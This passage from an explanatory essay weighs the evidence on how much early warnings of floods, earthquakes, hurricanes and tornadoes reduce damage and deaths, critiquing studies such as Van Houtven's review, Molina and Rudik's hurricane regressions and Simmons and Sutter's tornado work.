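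Both sets of figures are open to doubt. Respondents ticked items on a checklist, sometimes years after the flood, and the values were about half of what the official British manual implied, although this should not affect the percentages much. People who had been flooded before were more likely to receive a warning and also saved more, so savings attributed to the warning may be due to experience. In the larger group without that experience, a warning did make a statistically significant difference. The long warnings mostly came on slow rivers, where people have more time to act anyway. The regressions by Tunstall and colleagues included many possible influences but explained only 12 to 13 percent of the variation in savings.

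The formula assumes that a household which responds effectively saves everything it could, but only 15 percent of the surveyed households reported saving everything. It also treats frail people and people living alone as unable to act, which the survey did not support. It does not count cars saved, or the damage prevented by flood gates, by sandbags, or by temporary barriers that protect a whole street. The barriers could save far more than carrying furniture does, because they also protect walls and floors.

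That last choice matters a great deal in the German town of Grimma, for which Van Houtven describes two estimates, both based partly on surveys taken after the 2002 flood. Tapsell and colleagues counted what residents could save by their own efforts and put the benefit of warnings at about 6 percent of residential damage. Priest and colleagues also counted flood gates and other structures that people operate when a warning comes, and estimated a reduction of 73 percent. Somebody has to have paid for the gates beforehand, so much of the larger reduction is due to mitigation and readiness.

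### Four hundred euros for one

Pappenberger and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a flood forecasting system for the whole of Europe could bring benefits of roughly 400 euros for every euro spent, according to Van Houtven. They took their response rates from older surveys, including the British ones, and unlike most people who borrow such figures, they allowed for missed floods and false alarms. They did not count what households spend on protecting themselves.

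That omission probably explains little of the high ratio. In Day's calculation, moving belongings cost about a fifth of what it saved, and taking a fifth off 400 still leaves 320. The ratio is high because a forecasting centre costs little compared with flood damage across a continent, so the result is very sensitive to which costs and benefits are counted.

The estimated return on flood forecasting depends on which savings and costs are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecasting centre costs 1 million euros a year and covers rivers whose floods do 5 billion euros of damage a year. If warnings avoid 6 percent of that damage, as in the lower estimate for Grimma, they save 300 million euros, a return of 300 to 1. If people would have saved three quarters of that anyway, by watching the river or because their national forecasters would have warned them, the return is 75 to 1.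 But a continental forecast is useful only if national agencies check it, pass it on and keep their own gauges and telephone systems running. If 20 million euros a year of the agencies' costs are also counted, the return is 75 million divided by 21 million, or 3.6 to 1.

Cheap technology does not guarantee a high ratio either. Rose and colleagues (2023) studied low-cost flood sensors across the United States and found a ratio of between 1 and 1.4, again according to Van Houtven. They used Day's work, among others, to convert hours of warning into savings, and relied on much the same kind of evidence as the European study.

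An average return of 400 to 1 would also be a poor guide to the return on the next euro spent. Once a continent has a forecasting centre, a second one would save far less, and the money might be better spent on telephone lists in towns that the first centre's warnings do not reach.

### Ten percent in an hour, thirty percent in a day

People discussing early warning often use two round figures, that an hour's notice cuts damage by 10 percent and that 24 hours' notice cuts it by 30 percent. The Global Commission on Adaptation used the second in 2019. Flood research supports both figures only as estimates of what could happen if nearly everything went well.

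The closest match for the 30 percent figure is Day's estimate that more than 24 hours' warning on the Susquehanna would prevent 30 percent of residential damage if every household responded. With ordinary response, the British chain gives a saving of less than 6 percent for warnings of more than eight hours. In northern Bangladesh, researchers asked over 2,000 households what they would expect to save with better warnings, and the average answer was 5.5 percent with three days' notice and 6.3 percent with eight days' notice.

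In some real floods, damage has fallen by around 30 percent or more. Van Houtven describes two similar floods on the Dutch part of the Meuse, in 1993 and 1995. The 1995 flood did 35 percent less damage, but people had both longer warnings and experience from the earlier flood, and the Dutch researchers said they could not separate the two effects. In Lismore, an Australian town used to flooding, households avoided an estimated 48 percent of the damage they would otherwise have suffered, and businesses avoided more, though the researcher considered this a best case.

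Estimates of the damage avoided with one hour's warning fall on both sides of 10 percent. The Nottingham engineers thought households could avoid 7 percent of damage with half an hour's warning and 25 percent with two hours'. Verkade and Werner's estimate of 2 percent for Glasgow would rise to about 4 percent if everyone responded. Firms surveyed in Austria and Spain thought they could save 20 percent on average with an hour's notice of a flash flood, but only 12 returned usable questionnaires.

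In 1997 Stallings estimated that American river forecasts provided an average benefit of $1.39 billion a year. Stallings assumed, based on studies published between 1939 and 1976, that warnings cut total flood damage by 10 percent regardless of lead time. A 2002 update by the National Hydrologic Warning Council put the benefit at $1.6 billion a year. Both figures depend on the 10 percent assumption, so if the true share were 5 percent, the benefit would be half as large.

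Neither claim can be converted into a constant rate per hour. If the first hour saves 10 percent and 24 hours save 30 percent, the other 23 hours add less than one percentage point each on average, and the Day curve suggests that the last few add almost nothing.

### What the flood studies leave open

Only 15 of the 66 studies Van Houtven reviewed try to value forecasts by tracing how they affect people's decisions. Most of the others estimate avoided damage but ignore what people spend to avoid it and what false alarms cost them. Eleven of the 66 concern the United States. Van Houtven found an American survey that asked farmers what they would pay for better flood forecasts, but none that examined what households or businesses did to protect themselves. American agencies that need estimates still rely mostly on expert judgement, some of it more than 50 years old.

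The largest body of real data comes from Germany, where researchers have questioned thousands of flooded households since 2002. After the 2002 floods, households that reported larger losses tended to have had longer warnings, the opposite of what the Day curve predicts. This does not necessarily contradict the curve, because big rivers give long warnings and can also put deep water in houses for days, so a simple comparison may reflect the type of river rather than the effect of the warning. Several research teams later combined data from different floods and allowed for other influences on damage, but none found strong evidence that warnings or emergency measures reduced it.

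Van Houtven thinks this may reflect the difficulty of isolating cause and effect more than a real absence of savings. I take this explanation seriously because the British surveys imply that a warning could reduce total damage by as little as 1 or 2 percent, which would be hard to detect among houses whose losses vary greatly for other reasons. Van Houtven recommends looking for natural experiments, such as a warning system that fails in one region for technical reasons. He also found no study that measured how many deaths or injuries flood warnings prevent, although preventing them is a main purpose of every warning system.

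### Earthquakes: buying seconds

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second and usually do little harm. S waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second and shake the ground harder, and they and the waves that follow them do most of the damage. Sensors near the epicentre detect the P waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size, and a warning goes out at close to the speed of light. People far enough away receive it before the S waves arrive.

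The lead time is roughly the distance from the epicentre divided by 3.5, minus the seconds needed to produce the alert. The table applies this formula to the 4 to 20 seconds that McGuire and colleagues found for first messages on the American West Coast. It ignores the depth of the earthquake and the time a phone takes to receive the message.

| Distance from epicentre | S waves arrive after | Lead time, alert at 4 s | Lead time, alert at 10 s | Lead time, alert at 20 s |
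|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 s | 2 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 s | 10 s | 4 s | None |
| 100 km | 29 s | 25 s | 19 s | 9 s |
| 200 km | 57 s | 53 s | 47 s | 37 s |

Shaking weakens with distance, so in a moderate earthquake most places far enough away to get a useful warning are shaken too weakly to need one. Each second saved in producing the alert shrinks the radius of the zone without warning by 3.5 kilometres. The extra second helps people just outside that zone most, because the shaking there is still strong.

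Large earthquakes are different, because they take time to grow. The break runs along the fault at perhaps 3 kilometres a second. Suppose a 200-kilometre fault starts to break at one end and a city lies at the other. The strongest shaking reaches the city about 65 seconds later, when the break has come close. An alert sent 8 seconds after the start would give the city 57 seconds of warning, but by then the break is only about 24 kilometres long, and nobody can yet tell whether it will stop there, as most do, or run the whole length of the fault.

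If the system waits until it is clear that the city will shake hard, the rupture may be only 30 kilometres away by then. The rupture reaches that point after 57 seconds, the computer needs perhaps 4 more to register it, and the city's warning shrinks to about 4 seconds. This is the trade-off behind ShakeAlert's early alerts. By the cost-loss rule, many people should accept alerts for shaking that turns out to be harmless, since getting under a table takes so little effort. Waiting makes more sense for a surgeon, or for a factory that loses a day's production by stopping.

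One can estimate what such alerts could save by building a chain like the British one for floods, but for injuries instead of furniture. Suppose an earthquake would injure 10,000 people in a region (the numbers here are invented).

- 6,000 of them are too close to the epicentre to get any warning.
- Of the other 4,000, 70 percent receive the alert, which leaves 2,800.
- Half of those take cover before the shaking starts, which leaves 1,400.
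- Taking cover prevents the injury half the time, which leaves 700.

The alert prevents 7 percent of the injuries. The number prevented would rise to 1,000 if every phone in the region received the alert, or to 1,225 if faster sensors halved the number of people in the zone without warning. With these numbers, faster sensors would help more than wider reach. The total could be much higher or lower depending on how many people take cover, which surveys would have to measure.

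Bolting bookcases to the wall and strengthening weak buildings would protect all 10,000 people, including the 6,000 whom no alert can reach in time. Alerts can trigger automatic measures, such as slowing trains or shutting gas valves, that don't depend on people reacting within seconds. These measures are a form of readiness because somebody has to install them years before the earthquake.

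## Statistical studies of hurricane and tornado warnings

Engineers calculate what people could save with a warning, and economists have also studied real storms by comparing places that had a good warning with places that had a poor one or none. A tornado that forecasters see coming half an hour ahead is usually bigger than one they miss, so a simple comparison can make warnings appear to cause harm. Economists therefore use *regressions*, which estimate how an outcome such as deaths changes with one factor while other measured factors stay the same.

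### Hurricanes that were stronger than forecast

The most detailed study of hurricanes is *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik 2024, revised February 2026). It covers all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. The data contain 95,263 observations, each for one county in one hurricane.

For each county, they rebuilt the official wind forecasts from one, two and three days before landfall and averaged the three. They also worked out how uncertain the forecast was at the time. The National Hurricane Center expresses this uncertainty by generating 1,000 possible versions of each storm, based on its forecasters' errors over the previous five years. The forecast for a county is uncertain if its winds differ widely between versions.

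They first checked whether anybody acts on the forecasts. Counties that expected winds above 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties that expected almost no wind. The money pays for things like evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Counties that expected 20 to 25 metres a second received only $4 million more.

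They then estimated what forecast errors cost. The regression compares counties in the same state and hurricane that had similar wind and rain but different forecast errors, and it controls for lasting differences between counties. If two Louisiana counties got the same wind but forecasters underestimated it in only one, extra damage there is probably due to people preparing less.

| Forecast wind too low by | Extra damage per county | Extra federal recovery spending per county |
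|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 metres a second | $47 million | $9 million |
| 8 to 10 metres a second | $220 million | $20 million |

The larger error, found in about 1.7 percent of observations, is enough to put a hurricane one or two categories too low, and the extra damage comes to about 15 percent of a county's yearly output. Forecasts that were too high were associated with slightly less damage. Molina and Rudik warn against concluding that forecasters should exaggerate, because they did not measure how much people spent on unnecessary protection or how much exaggeration would erode trust.

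The main threat to this result is storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Molina and Rudik had no surge data, and cite estimates that flooding of all kinds causes about 60 percent of hurricane damage. Hurricane Katrina strengthened more than expected just before landfall, so the counties where forecasters most underestimated the wind were along its actual path, and some of those probably also had the worst surge. The estimates hardly changed when, in an appendix, they added controls for whether a county is on the coast and which side of the storm it was on. That is reassuring, but these two yes-or-no variables don't measure how deep the water was.

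### Counting protection that nobody records

A better forecast changes both how much people spend on protection and how much damage they suffer. Nobody records how many households bought plywood or drove inland, so Molina and Rudik needed a way to value forecasts without that information.

They extended the cost-loss model by letting people choose how much to protect, not just whether to act. They assumed that people choose the amount that minimises the expected total of protection costs and damage. At that amount, the last dollar spent on protection prevents one dollar of expected damage, because if it prevented more, people would buy more. So if a slightly better forecast slightly changes how much people spend, the change in spending and the resulting change in damage cancel out. The remaining benefit is that the storm surprises people less, and economists can measure this from damage alone.

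If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the value of a small improvement is

2 × σ × β,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error, a measure of its typical size, and β is the extra damage and recovery spending for each unit of squared error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β is about 5.5 million dollars, and σ averages 1.4 metres a second. Reducing σ is therefore worth about 2 × 1.4 × 5.5 = 15.4 million dollars per metre per second, for each county in each hurricane. In counties with weaker winds the estimated value is indistinguishable from zero.

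Because the errors are squared, large ones matter much more than small ones. With σ at 1.4 metres a second, the average squared error is 1.96, and the errors cost a county about $10.8 million per hurricane. If σ falls to 1.3, the average squared error is 1.69 and the cost is $9.3 million, a saving of $1.5 million.

The cancelling argument requires a single decision-maker who pays for everything and knows how reliable the forecast is. Households often have insurance, so they don't bear the full loss, and FEMA usually reimburses at least 75 percent of what local governments spend on emergency protection. If households protect too little, an extra dollar of protection prevents more than a dollar of damage, and the formula undervalues any improvement that gets them to do more. Towns spending mostly federal money might protect too much, in which case the formula would overvalue improvements that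 get them to do more. Molina and Rudik found that, for the same forecast wind, more federal protection money went to counties where the forecast was more certain.

### Two billion dollars per hurricane

After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the US government set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project in 2007. Errors in forecast wind speed fell by about 0.4 percent a year before the project and have fallen by about 3 percent a year since. For each of the 26 hurricanes after 2007, Molina and Rudik calculated how uncertain the forecast would have been if the old trend had continued, and used their formula to value the difference. They estimate that the faster improvement reduced the total cost of hurricanes, including protection, by 19 percent, or about 2 billion dollars per hurricane.

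The project spent roughly 250 million dollars between 2009 and 2019, so the savings from an average hurricane are about eight times that budget. Across all 26 hurricanes, the savings would be about 52 billion dollars, or 200 dollars for each dollar of the budget. Like the estimate of 400 to 1 for European flood forecasts, this ratio compares a small programme's budget with gains that also depended on other people's spending. Better satellites, aircraft measurements and computer models all contributed, and some of these improvements would have arrived anyway. The calculation assumes that without the project, progress would have stayed at its old slow rate.

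The 2 billion figure also has a wide margin of error. The 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 2.1 to 8.9 million dollars, which implies a saving of 0.8 to 3.2 billion per hurricane. When Molina and Rudik left out one hurricane at a time, the estimate was lowest without Katrina and highest without Michael, but omitting most other hurricanes changed it little.

Earlier drafts gave different totals. *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of one draft, reports a saving of 5 billion dollars per hurricane. That draft covered only 18 hurricanes, all either very strong or very costly. Adding weaker ones probably explains much of the later fall in the estimate, since the saving was 19 percent in both versions.

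None of these figures measures lead time. Molina and Rudik averaged the forecasts from one, two and three days ahead, so their estimate measures the value of a more accurate forecast over those three days. It cannot show whether a fourth day would help, or whether accuracy three days out is worth more than accuracy on the last day. They list the timing of forecasts as a question for future research.

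### Doppler radar and tornado deaths

In the 1990s the National Weather Service installed a network of Doppler radars, which can detect rotating winds inside a storm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 1999 before and after each local forecast office got its radar. According to *Study: New radar system cut tornado deaths* (2005), a news agency report on their work, the average lead time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes, deaths were 45 percent lower than expected, and injuries were 40 percent lower.

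"Expected" here means predicted from the features of the tornado and the place it hit. *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a slide presentation by Simmons from about 2010, lists these features: the tornado's strength rating, the length of its path, the time of day, the month and day of the week, and the population and economy of the counties it crossed. Simmons and Sutter used a Poisson regression, a method for counts that are usually zero, in which each feature multiplies the expected number of deaths. For example, a coefficient of −0.6 on radar multiplies expected deaths by e^−0.6, or 0.55, a reduction of 45 percent.

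With more years of data and more control variables, Simmons reports reductions of 30 percent in deaths and 44 percent in injuries. The earlier estimate for deaths was 45 percent, so this is a fairly large change in a figure that people often quote as settled.

Very little of the saving may be due to earlier warnings, although the average lead time rose by 4.2 minutes. The Weather Service records a lead time of zero for any tornado that had no warning (Glahn 2005), and Simmons and Sutter found that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35 to 60 percent. If their averages include the zeros, the average lead time for tornadoes with a warning was 5.3 / 0.35 = 15 minutes before the radars and 9.5 / 0.60 = 16 minutes after. On that reading, nearly all the increase in average lead time came from warning of more tornadoes, and the study is much stronger evidence for the value of having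 a warning than for the value of having it sooner.

### Longer warnings and more deaths

Simmons and Sutter tested lead time directly in a later study, *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008). They sorted tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 by length of warning and compared each group with tornadoes that had no warning. Injuries were lower with a warning, by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but with longer lead times they were higher than with no warning.

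Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more than a few minutes of warning. In his slides, Simmons estimates that the best warning halves the number of deaths. Between 2000 and 2004, about 45 percent of tornadoes had no warning or a warning of five minutes or less. He estimates that warning people of these tornadoes 6 to 15 minutes ahead would have reduced all tornado deaths by 21 percent.

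The increase in deaths at lead times beyond 15 minutes is probably not real. Simmons and Sutter report that it depends on five tornadoes, and they do not consider it robust. According to Simmons, 228 of the more than 50,000 tornadoes between 1950 and 2007 caused two thirds of all tornado deaths, so a single tornado can change an average substantially. Suppose that 1,000 tornadoes without warnings killed 50 people and 1,000 with long warnings killed 40. If one more tornado with a long warning kills 25 people, a 20 percent reduction in deaths becomes a 30 percent increase.

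In Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, Simmons explains that the largest storms, like those few tornadoes, nearly always get long lead times because they stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect. *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) reports that from 1998 to 2017 forecasters issued a warning for 67 percent of tornadoes in the weakest category, 84 percent in the third of the six categories and 100 percent in the strongest.

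This is *confounding*, in which something that affects the warning also affects the deaths. The regression controls for each tornado's strength rating and path length, which should remove much of it. But the population data are for whole counties, so the regression cannot distinguish a tornado that crossed a suburb from one that crossed fields in the same county. Time of day also matters, but Simmons and Sutter controlled for it. Ashley, a geographer, reports that in the 2008 regressions expected deaths were 64 percent lower in daytime tornadoes than in those late at night.

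Another possibility is that people with more time do dangerous things, such as trying to drive away. Simmons raised this after tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri killed 23 people, 8 of them in cars, but he did not know whether those 8 were fleeing or just happened to be driving. If long warnings sent people onto the roads, injuries should rise along with deaths, but warnings consistently reduced injuries, which is evidence against this explanation.

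More warning time may also be useless in the strongest tornadoes. Simmons says that if a tornado of the strongest category hits a house without a safe room, two minutes' warning is probably as good as an hour's. That could explain why long warnings save no lives in such storms, but not why they would lead to more deaths. People also need somewhere safe to go. Mobile homes were 7.6 percent of American housing in 2000, but 43 percent of tornado deaths happened in them.

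Safe rooms would help, but they cost $5,000 or more each, and few houses take a direct hit. Simmons concludes that public subsidies for them cost far more per life saved than most experts consider reasonable. For tornadoes, the economic case for warnings therefore looks stronger than the case for at least this kind of mitigation.

### A later look at lead time

Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, re-examined whether longer lead times reduce deaths, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2023. They counted deadly tornadoes instead of deaths so that one disaster could not dominate the result. They calculated the share of tornadoes that killed anyone in each five-minute band of lead time. They found no statistically significant link between lead time and the share that were deadly, and concluded that longer warnings are not the way to reduce deaths.

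The data do not support a conclusion that strong, because Chatwin and colleagues did not control for the strength of the tornado in that comparison. Since October 2007, 2.2 percent of tornadoes with a warning have killed someone, against 0.8 percent of those without. The gap exists because forecasters miss mostly weak tornadoes, and 93 percent of the deadly ones that had a warning were strong. Stronger storms also tend to get longer warnings, which could hide a real benefit of longer lead times.

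The sample is also small, since only 298 of the 12,889 tornadoes with a warning since 2007 were deadly. If these deadly tornadoes were spread evenly over eight bands of lead time, the confidence interval around each band's share would extend about a third above and below the estimate, so a study could detect only large differences in death rate between neighbouring bands. Cho and Kurdzo make the same point about Simmons and Sutter's work. They consider the effect on injuries proven, but say deaths are so rare that a statistically significant result is hard to get.

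### What false alarms do to the death toll

Roulston and Smith had to assume how much false alarms reduce people's response to warnings, but Simmons and Sutter tried to measure it in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They added the recent false alarm ratio in different parts of the United States to their regression for 1986 to 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. In later slides, Simmons reported smaller increases of 10 percent for deaths and 9 percent for injuries, and that the effect was statistically significant under all six definitions of the ratio that he and his colleagues tried.

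This is evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, although the regression does not measure whether people ignored warnings. Cho and Kurdzo note that the false alarm ratio depends partly on how often tornadoes occur in an area, how many people live there and the time of day. Where tornadoes are rare, residents may also have less practice and fewer shelters, which would raise deaths even if they trusted every warning. Simmons and Sutter control for population and time of day, which addresses part of this problem.

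Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead times have effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less readily to have fewer. In terms of the cost-loss model, forecasters' threshold for warning was already about right, at least for limiting deaths and injuries.

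After a deadly tornado outbreak in 2011, people called for fewer false alarms, and the Weather Service changed its threshold for issuing warnings. Chatwin and colleagues think forecasters began waiting until they were more confident. The share of tornadoes with no warning rose from 34 percent in 2007–2011 to 47 percent in 2012–2023, and typical lead times shortened. A regression with proper controls, using data from both periods, might show whether the change was worthwhile.

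False alarms also waste time, because people stop work to take shelter. Cho and Kurdzo included this lost time in a model of how coverage by the whole radar network affects the quality of warnings, and how that quality affects casualties and hours lost. They estimate that the existing radars provide about $490 million a year in tornado benefits, and that closing every remaining gap in coverage and scanning speed would add only about $260 million a year, before subtracting the cost of new radars.

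### Forecasts of heat, cold and ice

Hurricanes and deadly tornadoes are rare, so these regressions depend on a few dozen storms or a few hundred tornadoes. Temperature forecasts offer a much larger sample, because forecasters predict the temperature for every place every day. Hot and cold days also kill people, and some of the forecasts are wrong.

*Fatal Errors* (2023), by Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, applies the same method to temperature forecasts and deaths. According to Molina and Rudik, it found that halving forecast errors would save thousands of lives a year, with benefits worth billions of dollars after allowing for what people spend to protect themselves. This supports the hurricane result, and no single event can drive the temperature estimate. But the two studies are not fully independent, because both infer the value of accuracy from how losses respond to forecast errors.

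Accurate hurricane forecasts are valuable because underestimating a storm's wind speed adds much more to losses than overestimating it saves, and because overestimates also make people pay for protection they don't need. If a forecast that was 9 metres a second too low cost a county 220 million dollars, and one that was 9 too high saved it 220 million, the errors would cancel out and accuracy would be worth nothing on average.

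Halving errors in temperature forecasts would improve accuracy but not lengthen warnings. Anand's study comes closer to testing the effect of lead time. According to Molina and Rudik, it found that earlier forecasts of winter storms reduce traffic accidents.

### What regressions on past storms can identify

A regression can show the effect of a warning only if something other than the storm made the warning better or worse. The dates when forecast offices received their radars meet this condition fairly well, because installation schedules have little to do with upcoming tornadoes. Wind forecast errors within a single hurricane meet it less well, because forecasters make their largest errors in storms that behave unusually. Tornado lead times hardly meet it at all. To measure the value of extra minutes of warning, economists would need the kind of natural experiment that Van Houtven recommends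 for floods, such as a radar failure.

Warning accuracy improved over the same years as lead time. The national false alarm ratio fell between 1986 and 2004, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that this reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent. The radar study alone cannot show how much of the 30 to 45 percent reduction it found came from better accuracy and how much from longer lead times.

The hurricane regressions also control for lasting differences between counties, which removes the effect of any preparation that stayed the same from storm to storm, including most building codes, sea walls and evacuation plans. Molina and Rudik therefore estimate what a better forecast is worth given the preparation that American counties already had. Their estimates do not show how much less it would be worth if every house were stronger, or how much more if every town had rehearsed its evacuation. Measuring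 that would require a record of each county's preparation before each storm, and some counties would need to have prepared more for reasons unrelated to their risk.

Molina and Rudik compare the savings from better hurricane forecasts since 2007 with a simulation by Fried (2022) of investment in sea walls, raised houses and other long-term protection. They put the forecast savings at about half of what the best possible investment would save. But the simulation covers only the extra damage that climate change would cause and assumes that people invest ideally, while the forecast figure is an estimate of savings from improvements already made.

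## Surveys and trials of what people do with a warning

Regressions on hurricanes and tornadoes relate warnings to losses but don't record what people did in between. Researchers can learn this by asking people when they heard the warning, what they understood and what they did next. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2021) used 4,468 interviews with flooded German households to estimate how much a warning reduces losses, and how much of that reduction depends on the household knowing what to do.

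### Interviews after six floods

The six floods struck between 2002 and 2013. Each round of the survey covered one or two of them. The researchers listed the flooded streets and drew telephone numbers at random, and interviewers continued only with households that had lost money in the flood. Each interview took about half an hour and had some 180 questions, covering the depth of the water, the damage, earlier floods and how the household had learned of the danger.

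The German data count almost any advance knowledge as a warning, including a siren, a call from a neighbour or the sight of the rising river. In the British surveys, many people without a warning saved belongings because they could see the water coming. The German dataset would count those people as warned, so its unwarned group is closer to people surprised by the flood, which should make warnings look more useful.

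Kreibich and colleagues estimated the effect of three things:

- at least an hour's warning;
- at least an hour's warning that contained helpful information, such as how high the river would rise or how to protect the house;
- at least an hour's warning, received by someone who knew what to do.

People rated how clear it was to them what to do, from 1 ("completely clear to me") to 6 ("completely unclear to me"), and an answer of 1 or 2 counted as knowing what to do.

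### Matching similar households

Because the type of river affects both warnings and losses, each warned household would ideally be compared with an unwarned one that was the same in every other way. Kreibich and colleagues wanted to match on eight traits, including water depth, flood duration, earlier flood experience, precautions already taken and socioeconomic status. Even with three levels for each trait, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, more than the number of households.

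*Propensity score matching* avoids this problem by reducing all the traits to one number, the estimated probability that a household with those traits had a warning. Suppose a warned family had a metre of water in the house for two days and had been flooded once before, and the model estimates that such a family had a 70 percent chance of being warned. The researchers find an unwarned family with a score close to 70 percent and compare the losses. If the warned family lost 18 percent of the value of its belongings and the other lost 23 percent, the difference is 5 percentage points. The estimated effect of a warning is the average of these differences over all warned families.

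"Close to" can mean several things, so the study ran the calculation in five ways. One uses only the nearest match, and another uses every household within a set distance. If the five answers differ widely, the result depends on the method and deserves less trust.

### Warnings and knowing what to do

The average household lost 21 percent of the value of its contents and 11 percent of the value of its building. The table shows how far each condition changed those shares, in percentage points, across the five methods.

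| What the household had | Change in contents loss | Change in building loss | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour's warning | +1 to +6 | −1 to +2 | None |
| An hour's warning with helpful information | 0 to +2 | −1 to +1 | None |
| An hour's warning and knowing what to do | −3 to −7 | −2 to −3 | All five for contents, three of five for buildings |

Households that had a warning and knew what to do lost about 3,800 euros less in contents and 10,000 euros less in building damage. Average losses were 17,000 and 48,000 euros respectively, so each saving was a little over a fifth of the average.

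The saving on buildings is surprisingly large, given that Day and the British engineers assumed a warning mainly lets people carry furniture upstairs, which does nothing for the walls. Kreibich and colleagues think a household can do fewer things for its building than for its contents, but that keeping the water out, for instance with shutters, saves more when it works. Shutters, like the flood gates in Grimma, depend on earlier spending. The matching accounts for earlier precautions only on a scale from 0 to 2, so it may not fully separate the effect of knowing what to do from the effect of owning better equipment.

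Kreibich and colleagues conclude that warnings reduce losses only when people know what to do. That conclusion is stronger than the first row of the table supports. The standard error on most of those estimates is about 2 points, so they are compatible with a real reduction of 1 to 3 points in contents losses, which is 5 to 14 percent of the average contents loss. In the British surveys, a warning by itself saved a household roughly 4 to 11 percent of its contents damage, and the German data do not rule out most of that range.

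### How much of the effect is knowledge

The first and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile if both are exactly right. Suppose half of all households had a warning, half of those knew what to do, and the warning made no difference on average. To produce a 4-point effect, households that knew what to do must have lost 18 percent of their contents, while unwarned households lost 21 percent. Households that were warned but did not know what to do must have lost 24 percent, so the warning would have made their losses worse.

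Warnings seldom increase flood losses. More probably, these warnings helped a little and the sample was too small to show it, or people who say they knew what to do also lose less for other reasons. They may be handier or live in better-built houses. Matching removes only the differences that interviewers asked about, so it is reliable only if no others matter. Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption and that their list of traits may not fully explain why some people know what to do.

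Memory could produce the same pattern. Interviewers called about 7 to 18 months after the flood. Families with little damage may well have remembered knowing what to do, while families that lost everything may have remembered confusion. In that case, the size of the loss affected the answers about knowledge, rather than knowledge affecting the size of the loss.

Only 15 to 18 percent of the people approached took part. The interview ended if a household had no loss, so households that saved everything are missing, which probably makes the estimated benefit of warnings too small. Kreibich and colleagues did not report how much knowledge reduced losses for households without a warning. If it helped them just as much, knowledge would reduce losses without making warnings any more useful.

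The main finding is still more credible than a simple comparison would be, because the five methods gave similar answers for the third condition and the saving is large. But 13,800 euros is better read as an upper estimate of what teaching a household what to do would save.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Because knowing what to do seemed to matter so much, Kreibich and colleagues looked for traits associated with that knowledge. They used a *logit regression*, which estimates how each trait changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

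| Trait | Change in the chance of knowing what to do |
|---|---|
| Many precautions taken beforehand | +29 points |
| Warning contained helpful information | +27 points |
| Some precautions taken beforehand | +18 points |
| Earlier experience of floods | +18 points |
| Knew that the house was at risk | +16 points |
| Believed that private precautions work | +11 points |
| Warning came from the authorities | +9 points |

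Helpful information is near the top of this table, although it made no measurable difference to losses in the matching. The two results are consistent. If helpful information raises the chance of knowing what to do by 27 percentage points, and knowing what to do reduces contents losses by 3,800 euros, the information reduces them by about 1,000 euros on average. That is 6 percent of the average contents loss, too little for this study to detect.

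The same calculation for many precautions gives 0.29 × 13,800, or about 4,000 euros per household in each flood. This would be in addition to the damage that the precautions prevent directly, which Kreibich and colleagues put at up to 15,000 euros on average. They argue that spending on private precautions therefore reduces damage both directly and by improving the response to the warning.

In the decision model of the hurricane town, by contrast, stronger buildings made a forecast less valuable. Both results can hold, because most precautions protect a house only partly, and an owner who has sealed the cellar and thought about where the water would come in can make better use of six hours of warning.

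It is uncertain how much of the 29 points comes from taking precautions. Cautious people both seal their cellars and learn what to do, so a subsidy that persuaded incautious people to seal theirs might teach them much less. Kreibich and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say it shows only correlations.

### Germany, July 2021

All of these savings are in money. Forecasters warned of two recent floods that each killed well over a hundred people, and investigators have since traced what happened between the forecasts and the deaths.

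In July 2021, a slow-moving storm dropped more than 100 millimetres of rain in three days over large parts of western Germany. Forecasters had been predicting the weather system since Sunday, July 11, and much of the flooding came on the evening and night of Wednesday, July 14. In Germany, 189 people died. In *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,315 answers to an online survey from the two worst-hit states, collected within about three months of the flood.

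About a third of respondents had received no warning (35 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia and 29 percent in Rhineland-Palatinate). Of those who were warned, nearly half rated the warning as highly credible and only 9 percent found it not credible. But 85 percent of those warned did not expect very severe flooding, and 46 percent did not know how to protect themselves.

A flood warning in the district of Ahrweiler was accurate but misleading. At 7:35 in the evening, a phone app warned that the river Ahr would rise above 5 metres, well above the 100-year flood level of about 3.7 metres at the local gauge. The accompanying advice was to stay out of cellars and underground car parks, avoid driving on flooded streets and clear the drains. Within an hour, houses in one municipality were half under water. At 11:09 the district declared an emergency and told everyone within 50 metres of the river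 to leave, but by then leaving was dangerous. Helicopters rescued more than 330 people from roofs and trees.

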